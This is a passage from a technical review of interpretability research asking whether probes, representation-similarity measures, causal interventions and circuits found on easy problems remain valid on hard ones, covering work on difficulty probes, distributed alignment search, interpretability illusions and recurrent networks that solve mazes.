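The models' representations were more alike on the problems that most of the models failed. A different measure, the overlap between each problem's nearest neighbors in the two models, was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584). The same pattern held in an analysis that included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Similar representations of a set of research proofs in two reward models are therefore no evidence that the models' scores are right.

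Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. For everyday situations, CKA differed by only 0.007 between hard and easy problems, so the overall pattern depends mostly on science and misconceptions.

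Usama and Chang propose that attention explains why models' representations are more alike on hard problems. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In six models, it was spread more evenly over the tokens of problems that fewer models solved, with an average correlation of −0.43 between how evenly it was spread and the number of models that succeeded. Evenly spread attention might make activations less specific to each model. But Usama and Chang didn't change the attention to see whether similarity changed with it.

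The untrained networks had random weights and so had learned nothing about the problems, yet they were more alike than the trained models. Architecture alone can produce that much similarity, so any CKA value for trained models needs an untrained baseline.

The trained models' average of 0.612 is also hard to reconcile with values above 0.8 in both the hard and easy bands. Sample size could explain part of the gap, since the bands contain about 200 problems instead of 800, but the paper doesn't explain it. The numbers of problems that both models got right or wrong also vary from pair to pair, which makes those two rows less comparable. This is a single preprint, and it compares models with each other, not how one model processes easy and hard problems.

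### Same function, different representation

Similar activations would be good evidence of similar behavior if each function a network can compute required a particular representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that this isn't generally so. They analyze a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps,

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x,$$

whose hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the hidden activations become $Qh$. If $h$ has two uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance and $Q$ stretches one of them tenfold, the CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.71. Conversely, changing $W_2$ alone gives the network a different function with exactly the same hidden activations.

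Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network to recognize handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. In another simulation, they fitted a linear decoder to a linear network's activations and let the weights drift among equally good solutions. The decoder soon failed, although the network's outputs on the training data didn't change. A frozen probe could likewise fail after fine-tuning even if the model's abilities hadn't changed.

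Braun and colleagues conclude from one of their theorems that, in two-layer linear networks, hidden activations on the training data give no information about errors on a second dataset. Training inputs may not vary in every possible direction, and a network's response along the missing directions affects neither its training loss nor its activations on those inputs. But that response can determine how well the network does on the second dataset. If the training data consists of easy problems and the second dataset of hard ones, activations on the easy problems alone can't show whether the method will work on the hard ones.

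If a linear network is trained to tolerate small random changes to its weights, the data fully determine how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs. Training it to tolerate noise in its inputs doesn't have this effect. CKA should therefore be more informative for networks whose training favors robust weights, for example by penalizing large weights.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, expect hard tasks to narrow them too, because the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They define the difficulty of a task by how many nonlinear units a network is forced to use. Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of units in layer $\ell$ with which a network of a given architecture can bring its loss down to $\varepsilon$, and let $d_\ell$ be the number of units that layer has. Suppose network $A$ achieves this loss and there are exact linear maps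 from its activations to those of network $B$, both at layer $\ell$ and at the next layer. Then, under some technical conditions,

$$\text{share of } A\text{'s units that match single units of } B \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}.$$

If a task requires 80 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 80% of the units are guaranteed to match, up to a change of scale, but if it requires only 10, the guarantee falls to 10%. Further theorems show that if two minimal solutions to a hard enough task are linearly related at the last layer, they are also linearly related at every earlier layer.

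The two theories are compatible because they describe different networks. Much of the freedom that Braun and colleagues exploit in nonlinear networks comes from spare capacity that a minimal network lacks, such as duplicate units or units with no effect on the output. Large language models probably have a lot of spare capacity.

Usama and Chang's results don't contradict Yamins and Nayebi either, since the theorems are about tasks that networks succeed at, and most of the models failed the hard problems. If the theory does extend to large models, it gives little reassurance to users of easy-trained methods, because easy labels set a less demanding task and so allow more solutions that differ internally and then diverge on hard items.

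### How models encode difficulty

Activations on hard problems may lie in a different region from those on easy ones even if the model processes both the same way, because the model also represents how hard a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from activations at the end of the prompt. For competition mathematics, where the difficulty ratings were based on human success rates, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. For programming contests, the correlation was 0.81.

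The correlation was only 0.58 for grade-school word problems, whose difficulty ratings came from the success rates of language models. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the datasets also differ in subject and level, and grade-school problems probably cover a narrower range of difficulty, which would lower the correlation whether the ratings came from humans or models.

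Mahalanobis-distance detectors are prone to false alarms on truthful hard items. A difficulty direction could cause these false alarms even if the model judges truth the same way on hard items as on easy ones.

A shift along the difficulty direction could affect a frozen truth probe too. Easy items differ little in difficulty, so training on them does little to keep the probe from putting some weight on that direction. If the weight is 0.4 and every hard item lies 5 units further along the direction than a typical easy one, all the hard items' scores rise by 2. This leaves their AUROC unchanged but could push many false statements past a threshold chosen on easy items.

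Probes trained to predict difficulty in one language also work in others, so they aren't just picking up on English wording. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated about 4,000 competition problems into 20 other languages. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probes' predictions had an average rank correlation with difficulty for humans of 0.82 in the language they were trained on and 0.78 in other languages, using the best layer for each pair of languages. The probes may still rely partly on notation, because translation leaves formulas unchanged.

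Probes worked best on their own language at about layer 30 of 32, while transfer between languages worked best around layer 16. Using the late layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.18, but using the earlier layer for the probe's own language lowered it by only 0.01. As with quirky models, the layer that looked best on the training distribution was a poor choice for transfer.

The difficulty direction also seems to affect what a model does. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by adding multiples of the direction to its activations as it solved 500 competition problems. Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, shortened the answers and made the model write more code. Steering toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until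 it ran out of space, while the model steered toward "easy" found the correct answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preventing such breakdowns. They caution that the effects may be specific to this model.

They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, and fitted new difficulty probes at every step. Its accuracy rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty performed about as well as before or better, while probes for the model-based ratings got worse by up to 50% in early and middle layers. After adjusting for the number of training steps, they found that the model's accuracy correlated positively with probe performance for human difficulty and negatively with probe performance for the model-based ratings. They tracked only one training run, but the results suggest that fine-tuning can change how a model represents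 difficulty. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning with CKA could register such a change even if the representation of truth stayed the same.

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, that respond to problem difficulty. For each head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they set the other heads' outputs to zero and measured what remained along a difficulty probe's direction. Heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 more to hard ones. In a related model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, heads 10 to 13 responded more to hard problems instead. They found no clear pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

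Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the probe's average prediction for the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8, and the reverse change lowered it to 1.6. This is close to circular, because Lee and colleagues had chosen the heads for their effect on a difficulty probe. They therefore repeated the test with a separately trained probe and added random heads as a control. When they tried to make Qwen represent hard problems as easier, changing the selected heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.135, and changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. But the selected heads had a larger effect than random ones in the DeepSeek-trained model (0.653 against 0.073) and in Llama, where random heads had almost no effect.

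The evidence for specialized difficulty heads is therefore weak in the model where they looked clearest. If such heads exist, different heads will be active on easy and hard problems even when the model checks the answers in the same way. A researcher would have to intervene on those heads to learn whether they contribute to the answer or only to the model's representation of difficulty.

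## Interventions that test whether the same variables do the same work

A probe can read a feature perfectly even if the network never uses it. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that outputs only 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least three quarters of the dimensions in the larger space therefore have no effect on later computation. If the network represented truth along one of those dimensions, a probe could have an AUROC of 1 even though erasing the feature there wouldn't change any output.

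*Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations in language models become readable before they affect the output. In its experiments, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at one point in the network often didn't change the output, and stronger edits didn't help. The experiments covered only four families of tasks with controlled answer formats, so they don't show how common this delay is in open-ended text.

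To find out whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the variable and observe the output. Deleting it, as some studies of classifiers do, shows whether the output depends on it at all. An interchange intervention is more specific because it replaces the variable's value with its value from another run, so the researcher can predict what the output should be.

### Copying one check between two questions

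Suppose a model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $3." It might check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answer "yes" if both checks succeed. To test this, a researcher can copy the result of the first check from a source run into a base run.

| Run | Range | Price | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
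|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $5 to $10 | $3 | No | Yes | No |
| Source | $11 to $13 | $14 | Yes | No | No |
| Base with the source's first check | $5 to $10 | $3 | Yes (copied) | Yes | Yes |

The model should now answer "yes", even though $3 is not in the range and the model had answered "no" in both original runs. Copying the source's answer, its price or either of its bounds would have left the base answer at "no". A switch to "yes" is therefore good evidence that the copied activations encode the result of the check.

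In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the price, and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12. They also noticed that when the price is below the lower bound, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper bound, in which case there is no upper-bound result to copy.

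A researcher can copy the step-validity value from a school solution into the run on a research proof. She could also copy the value from the proof into school solutions and see whether it affects their scores as a value from another school solution would.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable seldom occupies a convenient set of activation entries, so researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace in which copying has the predicted effect. Let $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ be the activations at the same place in the two runs, and let the rows of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces the base activation with

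$$r_{\text{inv}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\, r_{\text{src}}.$$

The second term is the part of the source activation that lies in the subspace, and the first is everything in the base activation outside it. If $Q$ has a single row $v$, the formula becomes

$$r_{\text{inv}} = r_{\text{base}} + (v^{\top} r_{\text{src}} - v^{\top} r_{\text{base}})\, v,$$

so the intervention moves the base activation along $v$ until it matches the source.

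The researcher first writes down a high-level account of the task, such as the two price checks. For each pair of inputs, this account determines the answer $y_{\text{cf}}$ that the model should give after the intervention. DAS adjusts $Q$ to minimize

$$\ell_Q = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y_{\text{cf}} \cdot \log y_{\text{inv}} \,\right],$$

where $y_{\text{inv}}$ is the model's probability distribution over answers after the intervention. The loss is small when the model gives the predicted answer a high probability.

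The standard measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau(y_{\text{inv},i}) = \tau(y_{\text{cf},i})\right],$$

where $\tau$ converts an output into an answer such as "yes" or "no". An IIA needs a baseline. If copying should change the answer in only 30% of pairs, an intervention with no effect scores 0.70, provided that the model answers the base questions correctly.

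Because DAS is a form of training, it can overfit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the concern that a variable found this way might exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that this problem grows as search methods become more powerful. A high IIA on easy items therefore can't establish that the same subspace carries the variable on hard ones.

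### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues have come closest to testing the proposal to look inside the model. In each of five tasks, they identified the mechanism behind correct answers on familiar inputs, then tried to predict which answers to unfamiliar inputs were correct by checking whether the mechanism was still running.

| Task | What the model should do | Variable checked |
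|---|---|---|
| Names | Output the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Whether that name comes first or second |
| Prices | Say whether a price lies in a range | The two bound checks |
| Cities | Name a city's country | The country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option |
| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction to withhold knowledge of the books | Whether to refuse |

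Their main method is *counterfactual simulation*. In the name task, the model might read that Mary and John were working at the office and that John decided to give a book to someone. The right completion is "Mary", which is the first name. To check a new sentence, the researchers copy its position variable into the runs on several familiar sentences that the model handled correctly. If the model answered the new sentence with its first name, each of the familiar runs should now output its own first name. The score is the fraction that do:

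$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau(y_{\text{inv},i}) = \tau(y_{\text{cf},i})\right].$$

For the new input, the predicted answers can come from the model's own output, so the method doesn't need a correct label for that input. It doesn't need examples of wrong answers either. A low score means the variable doesn't reliably produce the kind of answer the model gave, so the model probably reached its answer some other way.

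*Value probing*, which requires less computation, trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from its subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the activation lies between "first" and "second", or far from both, the model may not have computed the variable properly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baselines. Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

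Each task had two shifts, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. It improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. The table gives results for seven of the shifts. For the confidence method, it reports whichever version did best on each shift, which a real user couldn't identify without labels.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
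|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: added distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

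The price task shows that the method that does best on familiar inputs can do worse after a shift. On familiar inputs, the probe at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. Changing the currency symbol lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.627 but counterfactual simulation's only to 0.856. Huang and colleagues also mapped which features could predict correctness. Many could on familiar inputs, but few still could after a shift, and those few coincided with the features that had a causal effect on the answer.

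Some of the gains are less certain. On the reworded Harry Potter prompts, the difference between 0.772 and 0.739 is smaller than the variation between runs. The method's score also depends on how one reads the model's output. With the changed currency symbol, a version that used the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of the parsed answer scored only 0.624, no better than confidence.

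### What the test assumes

Huang and colleagues chose shifts that change the surface of a question but not the task. For example, a sentence with Chinese names requires exactly the same steps as one with English names. Model accuracy fell, from 98% to 83% with the change of names, but no item required a longer argument or knowledge that people lack.

One experiment did vary the model's accuracy, by changing the examples in the prompt. Each prompt gave two examples from a single country before a question about a city. The model was 89% accurate with examples from Vietnam but only 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUROC of one confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93. The stability of counterfactual simulation is encouraging, but accuracy fell because the examples were misleading, and the questions were no harder for a person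 to answer.

The method also requires a correct high-level account of the task. A procedure for finding the name that occurs once clearly gives the right answer in every language, so the experimenters only need to check that the model is using it, as with the column method for addition. Nobody has such an account for a reward model that scores research proofs.

On MMLU, the account of how a model answers is only partial. The questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only mechanism they clearly share is picking the position of an option. A model can use this mechanism to pick an option it mistakenly believes is correct. On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. With the distracting option, confidence fell to 0.770 and counterfactual simulation rose to 0.810, but Huang and colleagues conclude that causal methods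 don't outperform confidence on this task.

A strong causal effect also doesn't guarantee that a variable is useful for prediction. IIA and AUROC generally rose together, but the relationship broke down as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a reward model could correctly represent the claim a proof is supposed to establish, then make a mistake at a later step. An interchange intervention on that early variable would succeed whether or not the final score was accurate.

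### From two people to three

The interventions described so far target single variables, whereas a circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a whole task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. Some of these versions differ in difficulty.

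They ranked a model's connections by an estimate of how much each contributes to the output, kept the top 5%, and replaced the activity of the rest with activity from a different prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1. Scores can exceed 1, because the connections outside the circuit sometimes work against the right answer.

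Rai and colleagues built 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, the wording or the kind of names and labels. They compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 Small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if, on the other version, it was less faithful than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

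The complexity versions come closest to an easy-to-hard test. The table shows three of them for Llama. In the first, the easy sentences mention two people and the hard ones mention three. The second is addition, and in the third Llama has to say which object is in a given box.

| Easy and hard versions | Easy circuit on hard items | Hard circuit on hard items | Hard circuit on easy items | Easy circuit on easy items |
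|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two and three people | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Sums of two and three numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Two and eight boxes | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Llama got every sentence right in both versions of the name task, so the drop to 0.57 comes from the circuit, which was found on two-person sentences and leaves out something the model uses on three-person ones. The addition circuits transferred fully, but that doesn't show that the model uses a single addition algorithm, since a circuit can consist of many separate heuristics. On a fourth task, continuing a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of versions in all three models.

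One-way transfer, the most common outcome, has two possible explanations. The hard mechanism may contain the easy one and add steps, such as keeping track of a third person. In that case, what a researcher learned from easy items is incomplete but still applies. Or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap, and the hard one happens to work on easy items too. The researcher may then have studied a mechanism that the model doesn't use on hard items.

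Comparing the circuits' connections doesn't settle whether they work the same way. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Llama's name circuits of differing complexity overlapped at between 0.47 and 0.51, which means they shared about two thirds of their connections. But circuits found on two halves of the same data overlapped at only 0.58, or 73% of their connections. The two addition circuits overlapped at 0.36, within the range of the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, yet they transferred perfectly. A better test would replace the activity of the connections found only in the easy circuit while the model processes hard items. If the hard mechanism contains the easy one, this should considerably impair performance on those items, unless the connections are noise or the model has backups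 for them.

Searching for a single circuit on easy and hard items together can hide a difference in how the model solves them. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems, which Llama solves using different circuits. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. Yet the single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 2% of its connections were in neither original circuit, so it was mostly a combination of the two. If researchers use both easy and hard items to find a circuit, the fact that it works on both is no evidence that they share a mechanism.

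Rai and colleagues propose grouping the items by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this largely separated the two versions without using labels for which version each item belonged to. On the other pairs, the results were not consistently more structured than those of a random split. The method may therefore detect a complete change of mechanism on hard items but miss a partial one.

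No published study appears to have taken a subspace that DAS found on easy items and tested the same intervention on harder ones. One could start with the name task by finding the position variable on two-person sentences, then copying it from two-person runs into three-person runs and vice versa. The high-level account would first need a third position, and it isn't obvious how the old variable should behave when the answer is the third name. A method trained on easy items would face this problem whenever a hard item requires a value that never occurred in the easy ones.

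### Waking a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can itself be misleading. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that simply outputs its input $x$. Its hidden activations are $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

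Now suppose a researcher copies along the direction $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3. The base activations are $(3, 0, 3)$. The projections onto $v$ differ by $2/\sqrt{2}$, so the intervention adds $(1, 1, 0)$ and produces $(4, 1, 3)$. The output is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had copied the input. But $v$ doesn't involve the third unit. The intervention used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

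Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in how GPT-2 Small handles the name task. They used DAS to find a direction for name position in a part of layer 8 that earlier analysis had found to contribute very little. They measured how much copying reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, where 0% means no change and 100% means that the preference disappeared on average.

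| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole activation of the layer 8 component | −8% |
| The DAS direction in that component | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Copying one direction had a large effect, but copying the entire activation, which includes that direction, did not help. Most of the effect also disappeared without the disconnected part. The direction found in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, instead kept nearly all its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction faithfully represents name position.

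Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the point for their small network, where the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the hidden layer's axes makes $v$ the direction that carries the input, while one of the other two new axes becomes disconnected and the other dormant. They consider the GPT-2 case different because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

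The two checks in the table, copying the whole component and deleting the disconnected part, are still needed despite the dispute over the word "illusion". Both take little compute, and for hard items they need no labels other than the model's own answers.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant on a set of inputs if swapping its values between those inputs has almost no effect. A direction that is dormant on school exercises could become active on research proofs. Activating it during the exercises would then reveal a pathway that the model might use on the proofs, but it wouldn't explain how the model handles the exercises.

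### Simplified models that fail on deeper nesting

Researchers usually simplify a network's computation when they describe a mechanism in it. For example, they might reduce the activations to a few dimensions and check that the simplified model still gives the same outputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found that such models can match the original closely on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023).

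Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers then simplified the model by reducing the vectors that determine where the second layer attends to four dimensions. The simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but their predictions diverged considerably on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect.

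Another test used strings nested more than ten levels deep, which is a true increase in difficulty. The original models were about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at some depths, such as 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. It seems to have kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the original used.

Another simplification had the opposite fault. It made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, which is how a person might describe the algorithm. This version matched the original on familiar strings and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on more deeply nested strings, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled hard items.

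Simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code matched the originals less closely on other programming languages, but showed no clear loss on more deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that deeper nesting made no clear difference because brackets in real code come with other clues. The loss on other languages was greatest where the model had to copy a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

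One partial remedy is to include hard items when choosing the dimensions, which requires activations but no labels. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, but the chosen dimensions could still miss a feature that varies little but matters on hard items, a weakness CKA shares. The models they studied were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain.

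### When an intervention has no effect

If copying a variable changes the output on easy items but not on hard ones, the model may have stopped using the variable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) lists other possibilities, based on experiments with a planted hint. The experimenters had established that the hint influenced the model's decision, but their interventions could fail to show that the model's explanation depended on the hint even if it did. The information might have been in a different subspace, in a nonlinear form, in a recoded version or in components that the experiment didn't cover. An intervention at one token position would also miss a pathway that requires coordinated changes at several positions.

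These possibilities are especially likely on hard items. The reasoning in a forty-step proof takes up many more tokens than in a four-step exercise, so a value that a researcher copied at one token in the exercise may be spread over several in the proof. Before concluding that the mechanism has changed, she should run DAS again on hard items, using the model's own answers in place of correct labels. If she finds a new subspace where copying works, the variable has moved but may still play the same role in the computation. If she finds none, the model may have switched to a different mechanism, or her high-level account may leave out steps that only hard items require.

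## Algorithmic tasks with a known answer at every difficulty

An ordinary program can compute the correct answer to a maze, sum or sorting problem of any size. A researcher can therefore train a network on small problems, predict its accuracy on large ones from an internal measurement that doesn't use their answers, and then check the prediction against those answers. Some of these tasks are also simple enough that the researcher can work out which procedure the network has learned.

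### Networks that take more steps on harder problems

Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. If $x$ is the problem and $z_t$ is the network's internal state after $t$ steps, then

$$z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t),$$

and a final layer turns the last state into an answer. Since the block has the same weights at every step, a user can run it for more steps than it took in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on easy problems and found that they could solve harder ones by running longer. They took each answer from the step at which the network was most confident, so confidence stood in for correctness.

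One standard task is prefix sums. The network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd, so 0110 becomes 0100. In the maze task, it receives a picture of a maze and marks the pixels on the path from start to finish. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) counts a maze as solved only if every pixel is right.

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave their network the original problem at every step, so that the problem remained available however long the network ran. They also trained the network to continue making progress from states it had reached after a random number of steps. They trained their maze network only on 9×9 mazes. When Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*,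 ran it for 3,000 steps, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size they tried, up to 99×99.

### Reaching the same state from different starting points

Extra steps help some recurrent networks and harm others. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to *path independence*. A network is path independent on a problem if it ends up in the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, wherever it starts. For example, the rule $z_{t+1} = (z_t + 1)/2$ approaches 1 from any starting value, but the result of the rule $z_{t+1} = z_t + 1$ depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

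They measure path independence with the asymptotic alignment score, which requires no labels:

1. Run the network on a problem from its usual starting state, often all zeros, and record the final state $z'$.
2. Run it on the same problem again, starting from the final state for a different problem, and record the new final state $z''$.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between $z'$ and $z''$, and average it over many problems.

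The table compares four of their networks on problems larger than those in training. The last column shows accuracy after a search for the most damaging starting state.

| Task | Alignment score | Accuracy | Accuracy from worst start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| 13×13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 64-bit prefix sums | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| 64-bit prefix sums | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

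Anil and colleagues then varied the depth, learning rate and training method of many networks. The score correlated strongly with accuracy on a mixture of familiar and larger problems, as long as the networks ran for enough steps. They plot the relationship but don't report a correlation coefficient. They found the same pattern in recognizing blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying features of graphs.

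Twelve prefix-sum networks were retrained under altered conditions to test whether path independence causes better generalization. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the alignment score and accuracy, and so did randomly varying the number of steps. Penalizing the networks for reaching similar final states from different starting points lowered both. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but varying the number of steps also gave the networks practice with longer runs, which could itself have raised accuracy.

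The score also tended to be higher for individual problems the network solved correctly, so Anil and colleagues suggest using it to check answers without labels. In networks that were otherwise path independent, low scores almost always came from runs that diverged. The check is therefore good at catching divergence, but a network that settles firmly on a wrong answer will pass it. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that building a network that always settles is trivial. For the network to be useful, its final state must also depend on the problem.

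Knutson and colleagues found that a maze network from Anil and colleagues settled into a single state on every maze tested, but its accuracy declined on mazes larger than 59×59. The network from Bansal and colleagues usually ended up alternating between two states, yet it solved every maze. Whether a network settles into a single state is therefore not a reliable test of whether its answer is right. These results don't refute the path-independence hypothesis, because it allows for cycles and Knutson and colleagues didn't vary the starting state.

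### A maze method that fails on loops

Knutson and colleagues also identified a procedure, dead-end filling, that largely matches what the network from Bansal and colleagues does. The procedure blocks off every dead end in a maze, then every dead end that this creates, until the only ones left are the start and finish. In a maze without loops, the only corridor still open is the solution, however large the maze is. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure leaves it open and the result includes more than the shortest path.

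Like dead-end filling, the network wrongly left loops in its answers when the test mazes contained them. It had trained only on mazes without loops. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when dead-end filling was wrong. Running the network for more steps didn't help.

Here the same mechanism produces right answers on one kind of harder problem and wrong answers on another. A researcher who had identified the mechanism as dead-end filling could predict the failure without an answer key by working out what that procedure does to a loop.

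Her prediction would still be incomplete. All the training mazes started at a dead end, and when the start had several open neighbors instead, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling solves these mazes too, and people would hardly find them harder. The network therefore only approximates dead-end filling. Its agreement with that procedure on the 143,000 mazes overstated how closely the two match, because those mazes also all started at a dead end.

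Retraining on data with a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the new networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues couldn't identify a procedure that the retrained networks were following.

### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Truth probes do badly on multi-step equations, but this doesn't show how language models calculate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied this in four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They gave the models problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68, and measured how much each neuron (a single entry in a layer's activations) affected the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

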